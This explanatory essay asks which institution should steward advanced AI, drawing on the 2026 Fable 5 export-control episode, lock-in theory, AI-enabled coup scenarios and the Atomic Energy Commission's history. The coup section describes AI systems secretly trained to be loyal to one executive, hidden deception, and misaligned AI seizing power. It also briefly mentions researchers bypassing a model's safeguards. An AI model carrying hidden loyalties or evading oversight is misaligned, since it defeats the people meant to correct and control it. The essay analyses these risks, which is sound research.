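# Who should steward the transition to advanced AI, and what kind of institution it should be

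## What does it mean to steward the transition to advanced AI?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work. A few private companies, most of them American, are trying to build it, and governments in Washington, Beijing, London and Brussels are working out how much influence they want over it. A steward is whoever has the practical power to direct, slow or stop that work on behalf of the people it affects. This could be a ministry, an intelligence service, a company board or a treaty organisation. People who study the question disagree about which would be best and how soon anyone has to choose.

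### Terms, and why the question has become pressing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as good as skilled people at nearly all mental tasks, but definitions vary widely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and draws on the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, lists a looser bar (doing most professions as well as a typical person) and a much stricter one (matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks). AI could meet the looser bar years before the stricter one, so a law that gave an agency new powers "at AGI" would need to specify a definition.

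Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a system more capable than a large organisation of humans.

One route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the term to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. AI systems do research that produces better and cheaper AI systems, which then serve as a larger research workforce.

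A quantity called r, the returns to research effort, determines whether that loop speeds up or dies away. If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. Progress holds steady at 1 and accelerates above it. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If AI did all the research, r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Those conditions are very uncertain. The estimates rest on limited historical data, and the acceleration may never start if experiments need ever more computing power as models grow.

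People treat this as near, or possibly near, because AI already does part of the research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI did 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August, figures that Chan and colleagues repeat. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the company's internal data that autumn and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly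 every 3.6 months.

Most of this evidence comes from work whose results a computer can check, and the evidence is weaker for work that needs judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. Genewein and colleagues say AGI may prove to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than the internet's. In METR's account of its latest tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which is a problem for any institution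 whose powers depend on a measurement.

The sceptics may well be right about the pace of AI progress, but that leaves less time to prepare than it seems to. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) studies four possible institutions for governing AI and expects them to take years or decades to build. Chan and colleagues cite extrapolations, which they call tentative, in which AI carries out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

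### Six tasks

Stewardship sounds like one job. It is at least six, and they call for different skills.

The most obvious way to steward the transition is to build the systems. Belfield put the cost of training one frontier model at $10–100 million in 2024 and projected $10–100 billion within a decade, which rules out universities and nearly every company. Builders set the pace of development and choose what to train a model to do, so they hold much of the power before anyone else sees the product.

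Testing means finding out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Testers need access, and at present the company that built the model sets the terms. Anthropic gave METR internal training data, unreleased results and interviews with staff, but kept the right to censor what METR published. Infobae reports that, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

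Somebody must also be able to permit or stop the training and release of advanced AI systems. Belfield describes how a regulator could do this before a large training run, much as regulators approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments in advance, and again before release. But companies use their newest systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out, so between these two checks a model could speed up research inside a company for months without reaching a release decision.

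Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, need separate protection because anyone who copies them has the model. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have defined five levels of security for weights. Belfield judged in 2024 that no company met the third level, which should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. He thought only the fourth and fifth levels would hold off a determined state, and he expected companies to need help from intelligence and security agencies to reach them.

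Sharing the gains means sharing both money and access. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so if its government owned a project outright, the other 95.8% would have no stake in it.

The remaining task is dealing with other states, which companies are least able to do alone. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) names two preconditions for benefiting from AI at all: an arrangement in which humans keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps competitors reasonably stable. A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead may threaten or attack before that happens, so somebody has to negotiate with other states, reassure them and decide what may cross borders.

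### One release, several institutions

No rule requires one institution to hold all six. In June 2026, several institutions held parts of them at once, over a model that some officials thought dangerous.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

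Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing unit in the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

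The severity of the bypass is still disputed. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports the government's claim that the bypass gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic denies this and says that several weaker models found the same flaws when it tested them. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results because its product was off the market, though it also says that CAISI rated its safeguards very highly.

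Anthropic built the model and controlled its weights. Amazon, CAISI and Anthropic itself all tested it. The Commerce Department stopped it and then permitted it. Because the order restricted access by nationality, the department was also making blunt foreign policy. Access, one of the gains, had been the company's to grant and now required the government's approval. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its own GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objecting to "the government picking the customers". In a statement on the day of the order, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a transparent process set out in statute and said the order did not follow one.

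### Steward, owner and regulator

A steward of the transition to advanced AI is whoever can actually direct, restrain or stop the work, and ought to use that power for others' benefit. An owner holds the shares, the profits and any votes that come with them. A regulator sets and enforces rules for other people's projects.

A government that ran its own AI project would fill all three roles, and so would regulate itself. More often, different parties fill them. Bostrom divides governance into two parts, the ownership and control of an AGI project and the rules that governments impose. In his example of a publicly traded AGI company, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand, so many owners would have almost no say. The US government, without owning any of the company, could forbid a product or halt development until the company met safety standards.

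Legal power is also not enough, because an agency may not know about the activity it has the authority to stop. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to report.

For eighteen days in June, the Commerce Department came close to being the steward of two models, because it had the power to stop them and used it. Whether it acted "for others" depends on who counts as others, since its order excluded people for being foreign.

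### Institutional character

Two institutions with the same legal powers can use them very differently because their characters differ. An institution's character consists of its mandate, habits of secrecy, staff culture, incentives and lines of accountability. An intelligence agency and a standards institute, for example, differ in all five.

| | Intelligence agency | Standards institute |
|---|---|---|
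| Mandate | Learn what foreign powers hide, and give its own government an advantage | Develop measurements and standards that everyone can use |
| Secrecy | Staff classify by default and publish rarely | Staff publish by default and keep back mainly companies' confidential data |
| Culture | Vetted officials who share information only with those who need it | Scientists and engineers who expect outsiders to check their work |
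| Incentives | Credit for warning and advantage; heavy blame for a leak or a missed attack | Credit when others adopt its methods; blame for error or for favouring one firm |
| Accountability | Answers to the executive, and to a few legislators and judges behind closed doors | Answers to a parent department and the legislature, mostly in public |

Real institutions mix these types. Intelligence agencies also publish security advice, and standards institutes also handle secrets. But the types still tend to act differently. If staff at a standards institute found a new way to break a model's safeguards, they would normally tell the developer and, once it was safe, everyone else. Staff at an intelligence agency would have to weigh disclosure against using the flaw on a foreign target, and their mandate gives them a reason to keep it secret.

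Openness also has drawbacks. A standards institute usually cannot compel anybody, and its staff have little practice at keeping out spies. Belfield lists the demanding measures that do keep spies out, such as intrusive vetting of finances and private life, prior approval for travel to conferences, and cramped, windowless rooms where personal devices are forbidden. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research if AI companies adopt them.

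### The candidates, and how to compare them

Five candidates recur in the debate: security agencies, civilian public bodies, AI companies, a single national project that absorbs or replaces its rivals, and a group of countries acting together. Some proposals are hybrids. Bostrom's, for example, keeps AGI inside companies but opens their shares to investors and governments around the world.

The list mixes answers to two questions. "Security agency", "civilian body" and "company" describe who is in charge, while "national project" and "group of countries" describe how many projects there should be and which states take part. A national project could be led by a general or by a civilian commission, and those would be very different stewards.

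A bad choice might also be very hard to reverse, a condition that writers on the subject call lock-in, so it makes sense to settle the criteria before the candidate. Belfield offers seven. A project to develop advanced AI should be:

- **Legitimate**: people widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits broadly.
- **Secure**: its physical, personnel and computer security keep the system away from outsiders who might misuse it.
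- **Safe**: nobody deploys the system until rigorous testing has shown that it is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and will not cause a catastrophic accident.
- **Non-adversarial**: it does not feed a race in which developers cut corners.
- **Peaceful**: it does not risk instability or war, for instance because another state sees it as a threat.
- **Hard to misuse**: the people who run it cannot easily turn it against others' rights or against democracy.
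- **Feasible**: it has a decent chance of happening.

He then ranks three arrangements on each: private projects, a single country's project, and the US-led partnership with allies and companies that he proposes. The ranks are his judgements, and he says the field has no consensus. He also puts all national projects in one category, without separating those under a security agency from those under civilians.

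Even so, the national project ranks first for security and last for peacefulness, and the two goals conflict. Strict vetting and sealed buildings keep out thieves, but also anyone who could tell a rival government what the project is doing. A rival that cannot tell whether a big training run has begun has to guess, and it may race or make threats if it guesses wrong. Belfield partly blames secrecy for the American "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares of the Cold War, which encouraged arms racing. Sharing redacted test results with an adversary might ease tensions, but he thinks a single country could hide a training run more easily than a partnership could, and an adversary would presumably know that.

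The national project also comes last for resistance to misuse. Belfield defines security as protection against outsiders, whereas misuse is what insiders might do. Secrecy helps with security but makes misuse harder to catch. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, existed, and Bostrom notes that Vice-President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt had died.

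## How much does the choice of steward matter?

Once Truman knew about the bomb, he and Congress could still decide who would manage it, and later presidents and Congresses could change what they had decided. Several writers on advanced AI think that the world may get no second chance of that kind. Their argument, pieced together from several works, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI may give whoever controls it decisive power over everyone else.
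2. Early arrangements for controlling it may become permanent.
3. Outside checks, such as courts, elections, rival firms and foreign governments, may be too weak or too slow to correct a bad controller.
4. So the controller's character shapes how things turn out in the long run.

Every premise contains a "may", so the conclusion is about a risk. A controller with decisive power would find it easier to stay in place and ignore its critics, so doubt about the first premise is probably a reason to doubt the other two a little more.

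### Decisive power over whom?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the top human experts in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. If such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, a company could probably run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. The copies would work day and night and think much faster than people. Whoever directed them could put far more labour into military research than the whole world does now.

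Davidson and colleagues expect very few organisations to reach that position, because training costs keep rising, the first project to automate its own research could gain a large lead over the rest, and governments may merge projects to keep them secure.

The doubts are mostly about whether a lead in AI would give one country power over others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the fear that AI could cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons by finding its missile submarines or building a leak-proof missile defence. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect spies to copy whatever gave one side its lead. The paper leaves the question open, and compares people who guess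 what a superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

But missile submarines do not protect a country from its own government or a company inside its borders. A faction that wants power at home has to get past its own country's soldiers, officials and strikers, and Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. So the first premise is much stronger for power within one country than for power over the world. The extreme scenario, in which the first AGI project becomes a world government, requires both kinds of power.

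### Could an early arrangement become permanent?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how this could happen. They define lock-in as an important feature of the long-term future going from notably uncertain to largely settled. Human extinction would count, as would an institution that kept one set of values for millions of years.

No regime has managed anything like that, and Finnveden and colleagues begin by explaining why. Foreign armies invade, as they did to end Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders age and die, and their successors want different things. New technologies change what people value, as the printing press did when it helped spread Protestantism. Supporters rebel, or stand aside while others do. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with AGI and worldwide dominance could avoid all of these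 threats.

A steward would need to remember its goals exactly. Written texts are a poor way to do this, because they give little guidance in situations their writers never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store its goals as minds, either emulated human brains or AI systems that had discussed the goals with the founders, and start up a fresh copy to judge each hard case. Comparing several copies makes it easy to correct copying errors. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. If the copies are kept on different continents, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

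The institution would also need staff who kept acting on those goals. AI workers could replace human officials, who always have some other aims. The institution could test its AI workers in simulated crises, reset them often to a known state, and use freshly started systems to supervise those that had learned a lot on the job. Majority votes among the AI workers would cancel out random drift in their values, but would not help against a persuasive new argument, which might change every copy's mind in the same direction. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments and, at the extreme, halt progress in philosophy and technology.

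Finally, it would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could make more loyal AI systems than there are people, enough to have one watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and the price has tended to fall steeply.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, and they are clear that they do not show it to be likely. They are more confident about storing goals and resisting attack than about keeping AI aligned. They also assume dominance without explaining how anyone would get it. Their main claim supposes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post from a series that relies on lock-in to argue for the special importance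 of this century, describes the series' own treatment of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that is awkward for their argument. In it, the average dictator would last only four more years if nobody aged, so removing one cause of instability may do little while the others remain.

The choice of steward could matter a great deal even if its effects don't last millions of years, because an arrangement that lasts eighty years is permanent for most of the people who live under it. Lock-in could also happen gradually, without anyone noticing. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that first makes itself stable for a few decades, then uses that time to secure its stability for a few centuries, without having to decide at the start what it wants to fix in place. A steward with emergency powers could begin that process without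 intending to.

Permanence might be welcome in some cases. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people may want to entrench basic rights, or to build institutions that only voting or moral reflection can change. This makes the first steward's values matter more, because they would influence which things become hard to change.

### How AI could weaken the checks on power

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fire, clerks have to process the arrests and workers have to turn up, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues say that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. They argue that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI can do the jobs of soldiers and clerks, a leader no longer needs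 the people who might refuse.

One of the three risk factors they identify is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority, so the robots would carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because leaders have legitimate authority and it is hard to specify what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when different authorities disagree about the law.

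A chief executive could also order the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them ran military equipment. At present this would be very difficult. Researchers have trained AI to hide its aims, but when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and it took a lot of technical work that coworkers would notice. Once AI does most of the research, few coworkers may be left to notice. Detection methods should improve too, but an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it audits.

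The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Executives or senior officials could demand unrestricted versions, citing productivity or national security, and then use them to design weapons, break into an army's autonomous systems, or find weak points in a constitution. This factor is the hardest to dismiss because it applies even if AI has not yet been deployed in government or the armed forces.

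The three reinforce each other, and Davidson and colleagues tell a fictional story to show how. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project under a single director, Dr Reeves. He gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later one. No outside organisation has AI good enough to find it. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. The project's lawful structure gives him nearly everything he needs to do this.

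A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust the AI, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. If so, secrecy and centralisation would raise the risk of losing control to AI as well as the risk of a coup.

All of this evidence consists of mechanisms and invented scenarios, because there has never been an AI-enabled coup to study. The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 within three days of its release is also some evidence that outside checks can be quick. But Fable 5 was a public product that outsiders could examine, and a model that only a few executives can use gets no such scrutiny. The third premise therefore looks strongest for the internal use of AI.

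### A worked example

A formula shows how the premises combine. Suppose a country must choose between stewards A and B. Let s be the chance that the outcome depends on the steward. If it does, let pA and pB be the chances that A and B, respectively, bring about a good outcome. Let r be the chance that somebody later corrects a bad choice, and V the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one.

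Steward A succeeds at the first attempt with probability pA. It fails with probability 1 − pA, and somebody then repairs the failure with probability r. The chance that things go well in the end is therefore pA + r(1 − pA). For steward B it is pB + r(1 − pB). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives (1 − r)(pA − pB), and multiplying by s and V gives the value of choosing A over B:

s(1 − r)(pA − pB)V

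The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose s is 0.5 and A is ten percentage points more likely than B to do well. Choosing A is worth 0.04V if r is 0.2, but only an eighth as much, 0.005V, if r is 0.9. Two people can therefore agree completely about the merits of both stewards and still disagree about whether the choice deserves much attention, because one thinks mistakes are easy to repair.

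The formula's worst fault is probably that it gives both stewards the same r. A steward that works in the open, and that a legislature can replace, should be easier to correct than one that works in secret. Suppose the open steward has a 60% chance of doing well and the secretive one has a 70% chance, but people would correct 80% of the open steward's failures and only 20% of the secretive one's. Things then go well in the end 92% of the time under the open steward and 76% under the secretive one. With s still at 0.5, the open steward is worth 0.08V more.

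The formula also counts no loss from failures that are later corrected, although people may suffer or die before the correction. It uses a single V for failures that range from mild misrule to extinction, and people disagree about which outcomes are good. It assumes that a steward keeps the same character after taking office and that the government can tell which candidate is better. If the government picks the better candidate only 60% of the time, it gains only a fifth as much over tossing a coin as it would by always picking correctly.

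### Rivals and rules

Competition may force very different stewards to act alike. Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders want AI that serves their own interests, and that states that do not prioritize power are likely to lose influence to states that do. A race also encourages everyone to cut corners on safety. A cautious civilian commission and an ambitious general might then shorten the same tests to avoid falling behind, and the gap between pA and pB would shrink towards zero. Firms that fear losing customers to a faster rival face the same pressure.

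This objection is serious while rivals are close together. But stewards also help create the competition they face. Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. A steward could take that advice or ignore it. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides can easily disagree about who is ahead. A secretive steward makes such disagreement more likely.

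The objection also fits badly with the first premise. A steward with decisive power would have no rival close enough to pressure it into decisions, so competition would constrain it least when it was most powerful. Decisions it rushed during the race could still have effects afterward, for instance if a badly tested AI system went on to design its successors.

Rules may also matter more than the steward's character. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which societies stay free while the state and the public are each strong enough to balance the other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state the means to watch and control everyone, or by making private groups too powerful to govern. On this view, countries should put more effort into the rule of law and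 limits on government, and less into looking for a trustworthy institution.

But somebody has to apply the rules. Bullock and colleagues describe a field study of a government system for detecting tax fraud. Its model flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that these firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. A stricter law against fraud would probably have changed little. AI may widen the gap between rules and how they are applied, since a leader could ask it for legal arguments that make an improper order look proper.

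This disagreement is partly about words. Mandates and lines of accountability are part of an institution's character, and governments set both by law. A legislature cannot enact staff culture, but it can shape it slowly through hiring and promotion. In practice, the objection is a reason to start with the parts of character that a statute can change, and to be suspicious of any plan that relies on the good intentions of the people in charge.

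### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the first premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a technology comparable to electricity. In a passage the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they complain that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as something like a separate species.

They rely on the theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate inventing a method, such as the large language model, from creating a product, such as an AI code editor, and both from the long process in which people adopt the product and adapt to it. The slides show a big gap between models and products, and testing a model does not reveal whether a product built on it is useful. Aalborg University's course guide to the essay summarizes its conclusion that the effects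 arrive over decades and existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. In the formula, this means s is small and r is close to 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the search for a strong central controller could do harm. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI in few hands, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society.

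*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Bullock and colleagues similarly think that progress could accelerate in the medium to long term, despite delays from old computer systems, wary employers and slow-growing public trust.

A more direct reply is that the advantage of exclusive access does not depend on AI spreading through the economy. If a few people inside a developer have much stronger AI than everyone else, slow adoption outside could widen their advantage. Anthropic's figures on how much of its own research is done by AI suggest that adoption can be very fast inside a company that builds the technology, even if hospitals and tax offices take decades.

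Narayanan and Kapoor's view still makes the more dramatic coup scenarios less plausible. A secret robot army would take factories, materials and time to build, and nobody can hack an automated army until an army has automated. If armed forces adopt AI as slowly as other large organisations do, the remaining risk is that a leader could use AI for propaganda, political strategy and legal manoeuvring to help erode a democracy by familiar means. That is still bad, but opponents would have more time to resist it.

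Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast a median outcome and do not assign it probabilities. Someone who thinks they are probably right might set s at 0.05 instead of 0.5. If the gap between the stewards is still ten percentage points and r is still 0.2, the choice is worth 0.004V, which is small unless V is the future of a country or of humanity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that "normal" does not mean trivial and that institutions will have to respond quickly to effects they cannot foresee. So they too have reason to care how public bodies work, though they would care more about whether many bodies can adapt than about who runs any one of them.

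### The danger of creating the office

Some critics worry more about the job of steward than about who would hold it. Governments that look for the best holder of decisive power must first accept that somebody should hold it, and they may then create an office that would not otherwise exist. The office would attract people who want power and change those who got it. Most people behave tolerably well partly because they depend on others with roughly as much power as they have, and a steward that depended on nobody would lose that restraint. Even under a kind steward, everyone else would live by its permission, which is objectionable in itself, much as slavery is wrong even when the master is kind.

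This objection is strongest against a centralised project. Davidson and colleagues agree with much of it, and advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. But even if nobody creates the office, a company could gain the same power through commercial success, and nobody outside it would have chosen its leaders for the task. Decentralised development also has its own dangers, since many developers may find it harder than a few would to agree on high safety standards.

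The formula can mislead if it is used to decide whether to create a powerful office. Creating one raises s, because more then depends on whoever holds it, and probably lowers r, because a powerful holder is harder to remove. Both changes raise the value the formula assigns to the choice of steward, and both make a bad choice more dangerous. A high value is therefore a reason to choose carefully if the office will be created anyway, but not a reason to create it. Governments could instead divide the tasks of stewardship among several bodies so that less depends on any one of them, provided that none can quietly overrule the rest.

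## What followed when civilians were put in charge of atomic energy?

After the Army built the atomic bomb, the United States had to decide in 1945 who should control atomic energy, which, like advanced AI, seemed to offer decisive power. Congress argued for most of a year, then gave control to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC's record is probably the best historical test of whether civilian stewards behave differently from military ones. The test is imperfect because we can't know how the Army would have managed atomic energy during the early Cold War.

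### How the Army lost the bomb

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the Army. At the end of the war, the Army held the laboratories, the uranium and plutonium plants, and the few atomic bombs. In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. The Army helped draft it, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a historical commentary from The President and the Bomb.

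The bill would have created a commission of military and civilian experts with control over all forms of atomic energy, according to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021). Its members would have worked part-time. The U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an official account that was once top secret, says that serving officers could have joined the commission or filled the two full-time posts of administrator and deputy administrator. A general could therefore have run atomic energy from day to day. But the bill did not require that, and the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012), thinks that critics who called it a "military" bill were not entirely right.

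The scientists who had built the bomb disagreed about the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, J. Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not. These colleagues had put up with military control of research during the war and wanted to exchange ideas freely again. They particularly disliked the penalties for breaking security rules, ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. They lobbied Congress and the press, and some talked of breaking the Army's rules to force a showdown, according to Time's *The Guilty Men*. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill, and President Truman withdrew his support.

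Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December 1945. It called for full-time commissioners and civilian control of atomic weapons. Groves objected to both, and according to Atomic Archive, he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. Vandenberg then won an amendment that gave the armed forces a permanent committee to deal with the Atomic Energy Commission. The House tried to go further by putting one military representative on the commission itself, but Time reports that it backed down in negotiations with the Senate. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

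### Who got which powers

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the AEC more control over its technology than any American regulator has over AI today.

| | AEC | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Five full-time commissioners, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent | An officer heads the AEC's Division of Military Application |
| Nuclear material | Owns all plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could soon make enough for a bomb | No ownership |
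| Weapons | Develops, makes and keeps them; the President must approve production at least once a year | Receive or make them only if the President says so |
| Information | Decides which atomic data people may publish | A liaison committee must hear about everything that bears on military uses |
| Disputes | Must consult the liaison committee | The Secretary of War or of the Navy may appeal to the President, whose decision is final |

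Congress also set up a joint committee to oversee the AEC. Meanwhile, the United States was proposing international control of atomic energy, first in the Acheson–Lilienthal report and then in the Baruch Plan. The Act provided that any resulting treaty would take precedence over its own provisions.

The President's power to direct the AEC to hand weapons to the armed forces "from time to time" later mattered a great deal, as did the section on information.

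### Secret from the start

McMahon's first draft favoured openness, as the scientists wanted. Congress changed it after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. The final Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their material, or using that material to generate power. Everything in the category was secret unless the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. Ordinary secrets begin when an official classifies a document, but under the Act a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home would have created a secret. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret".

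The scientists had objected to ten-year sentences, but the Act their campaign helped to pass allowed twenty years for disclosing restricted data to help a foreign nation. It allowed the death penalty if the offender meant to injure the United States and a jury recommended it. Almost everyone had to be investigated by the FBI before seeing the data. The AEC could not even exchange information about industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. This rule shut out Britain, which had been a partner in the wartime project.

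Civilian control therefore did little to reduce secrecy, and in some ways the law was harsher than the bill it replaced. But legislators, not the AEC, wrote these rules, and they would probably have imposed similar ones on a commission of generals.

### The arsenal grows

The AEC took over very few weapons. When its first chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman in April 1947, there were about 13 bombs, all unassembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. The stockpile grew to 169 weapons in 1949, 1,161 in 1953 and 12,305 in 1959, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) reports that it peaked at 31,255 at the end of fiscal year 1967 and stood at 3,748 in September 2023.

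So a civilian agency built one of the largest arsenals in history, although Lilienthal resisted. In 1949 he thought the military's stated needs were arbitrary and saw no evidence that security required a big increase in production. Truman ordered a study, and its draft already recommended the increase before he announced in September that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Congress then pressed for more weapons, and the Korean War added to the demand. This is a fairly clear example of the previous section's argument that a close rival can push very different stewards towards the same decisions.

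The military might have built even more if left to itself. At congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put the Army's needs alone at 151,000 weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. He estimated that one field army might fire 423 atomic warheads in a day of intense combat. But Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said no major expansion of the AEC's factories was justified. The AEC was therefore not the only source of restraint, and Gavin's figure, a request from one service, is weak evidence of what a military-run programme would have built.

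### The armed forces get the bombs

Custody, meaning physical possession of the weapons, is the clearest test because the 1946 Act had settled it in the AEC's favour. The military kept asking for it. Excerpts from Wellerstein (2025) describe how officers used the liaison committee, which Vandenberg had intended as a channel for information, to press the AEC for solid reasons why the military should not have the bombs.

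In July 1948, a month after the Soviet blockade of Berlin began, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the armed forces. The military argued that it needed a single chain of command and that crews could not rely on weapons they had never handled. Los Alamos director Norris Bradbury replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. Truman sided with the AEC and publicly called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities".

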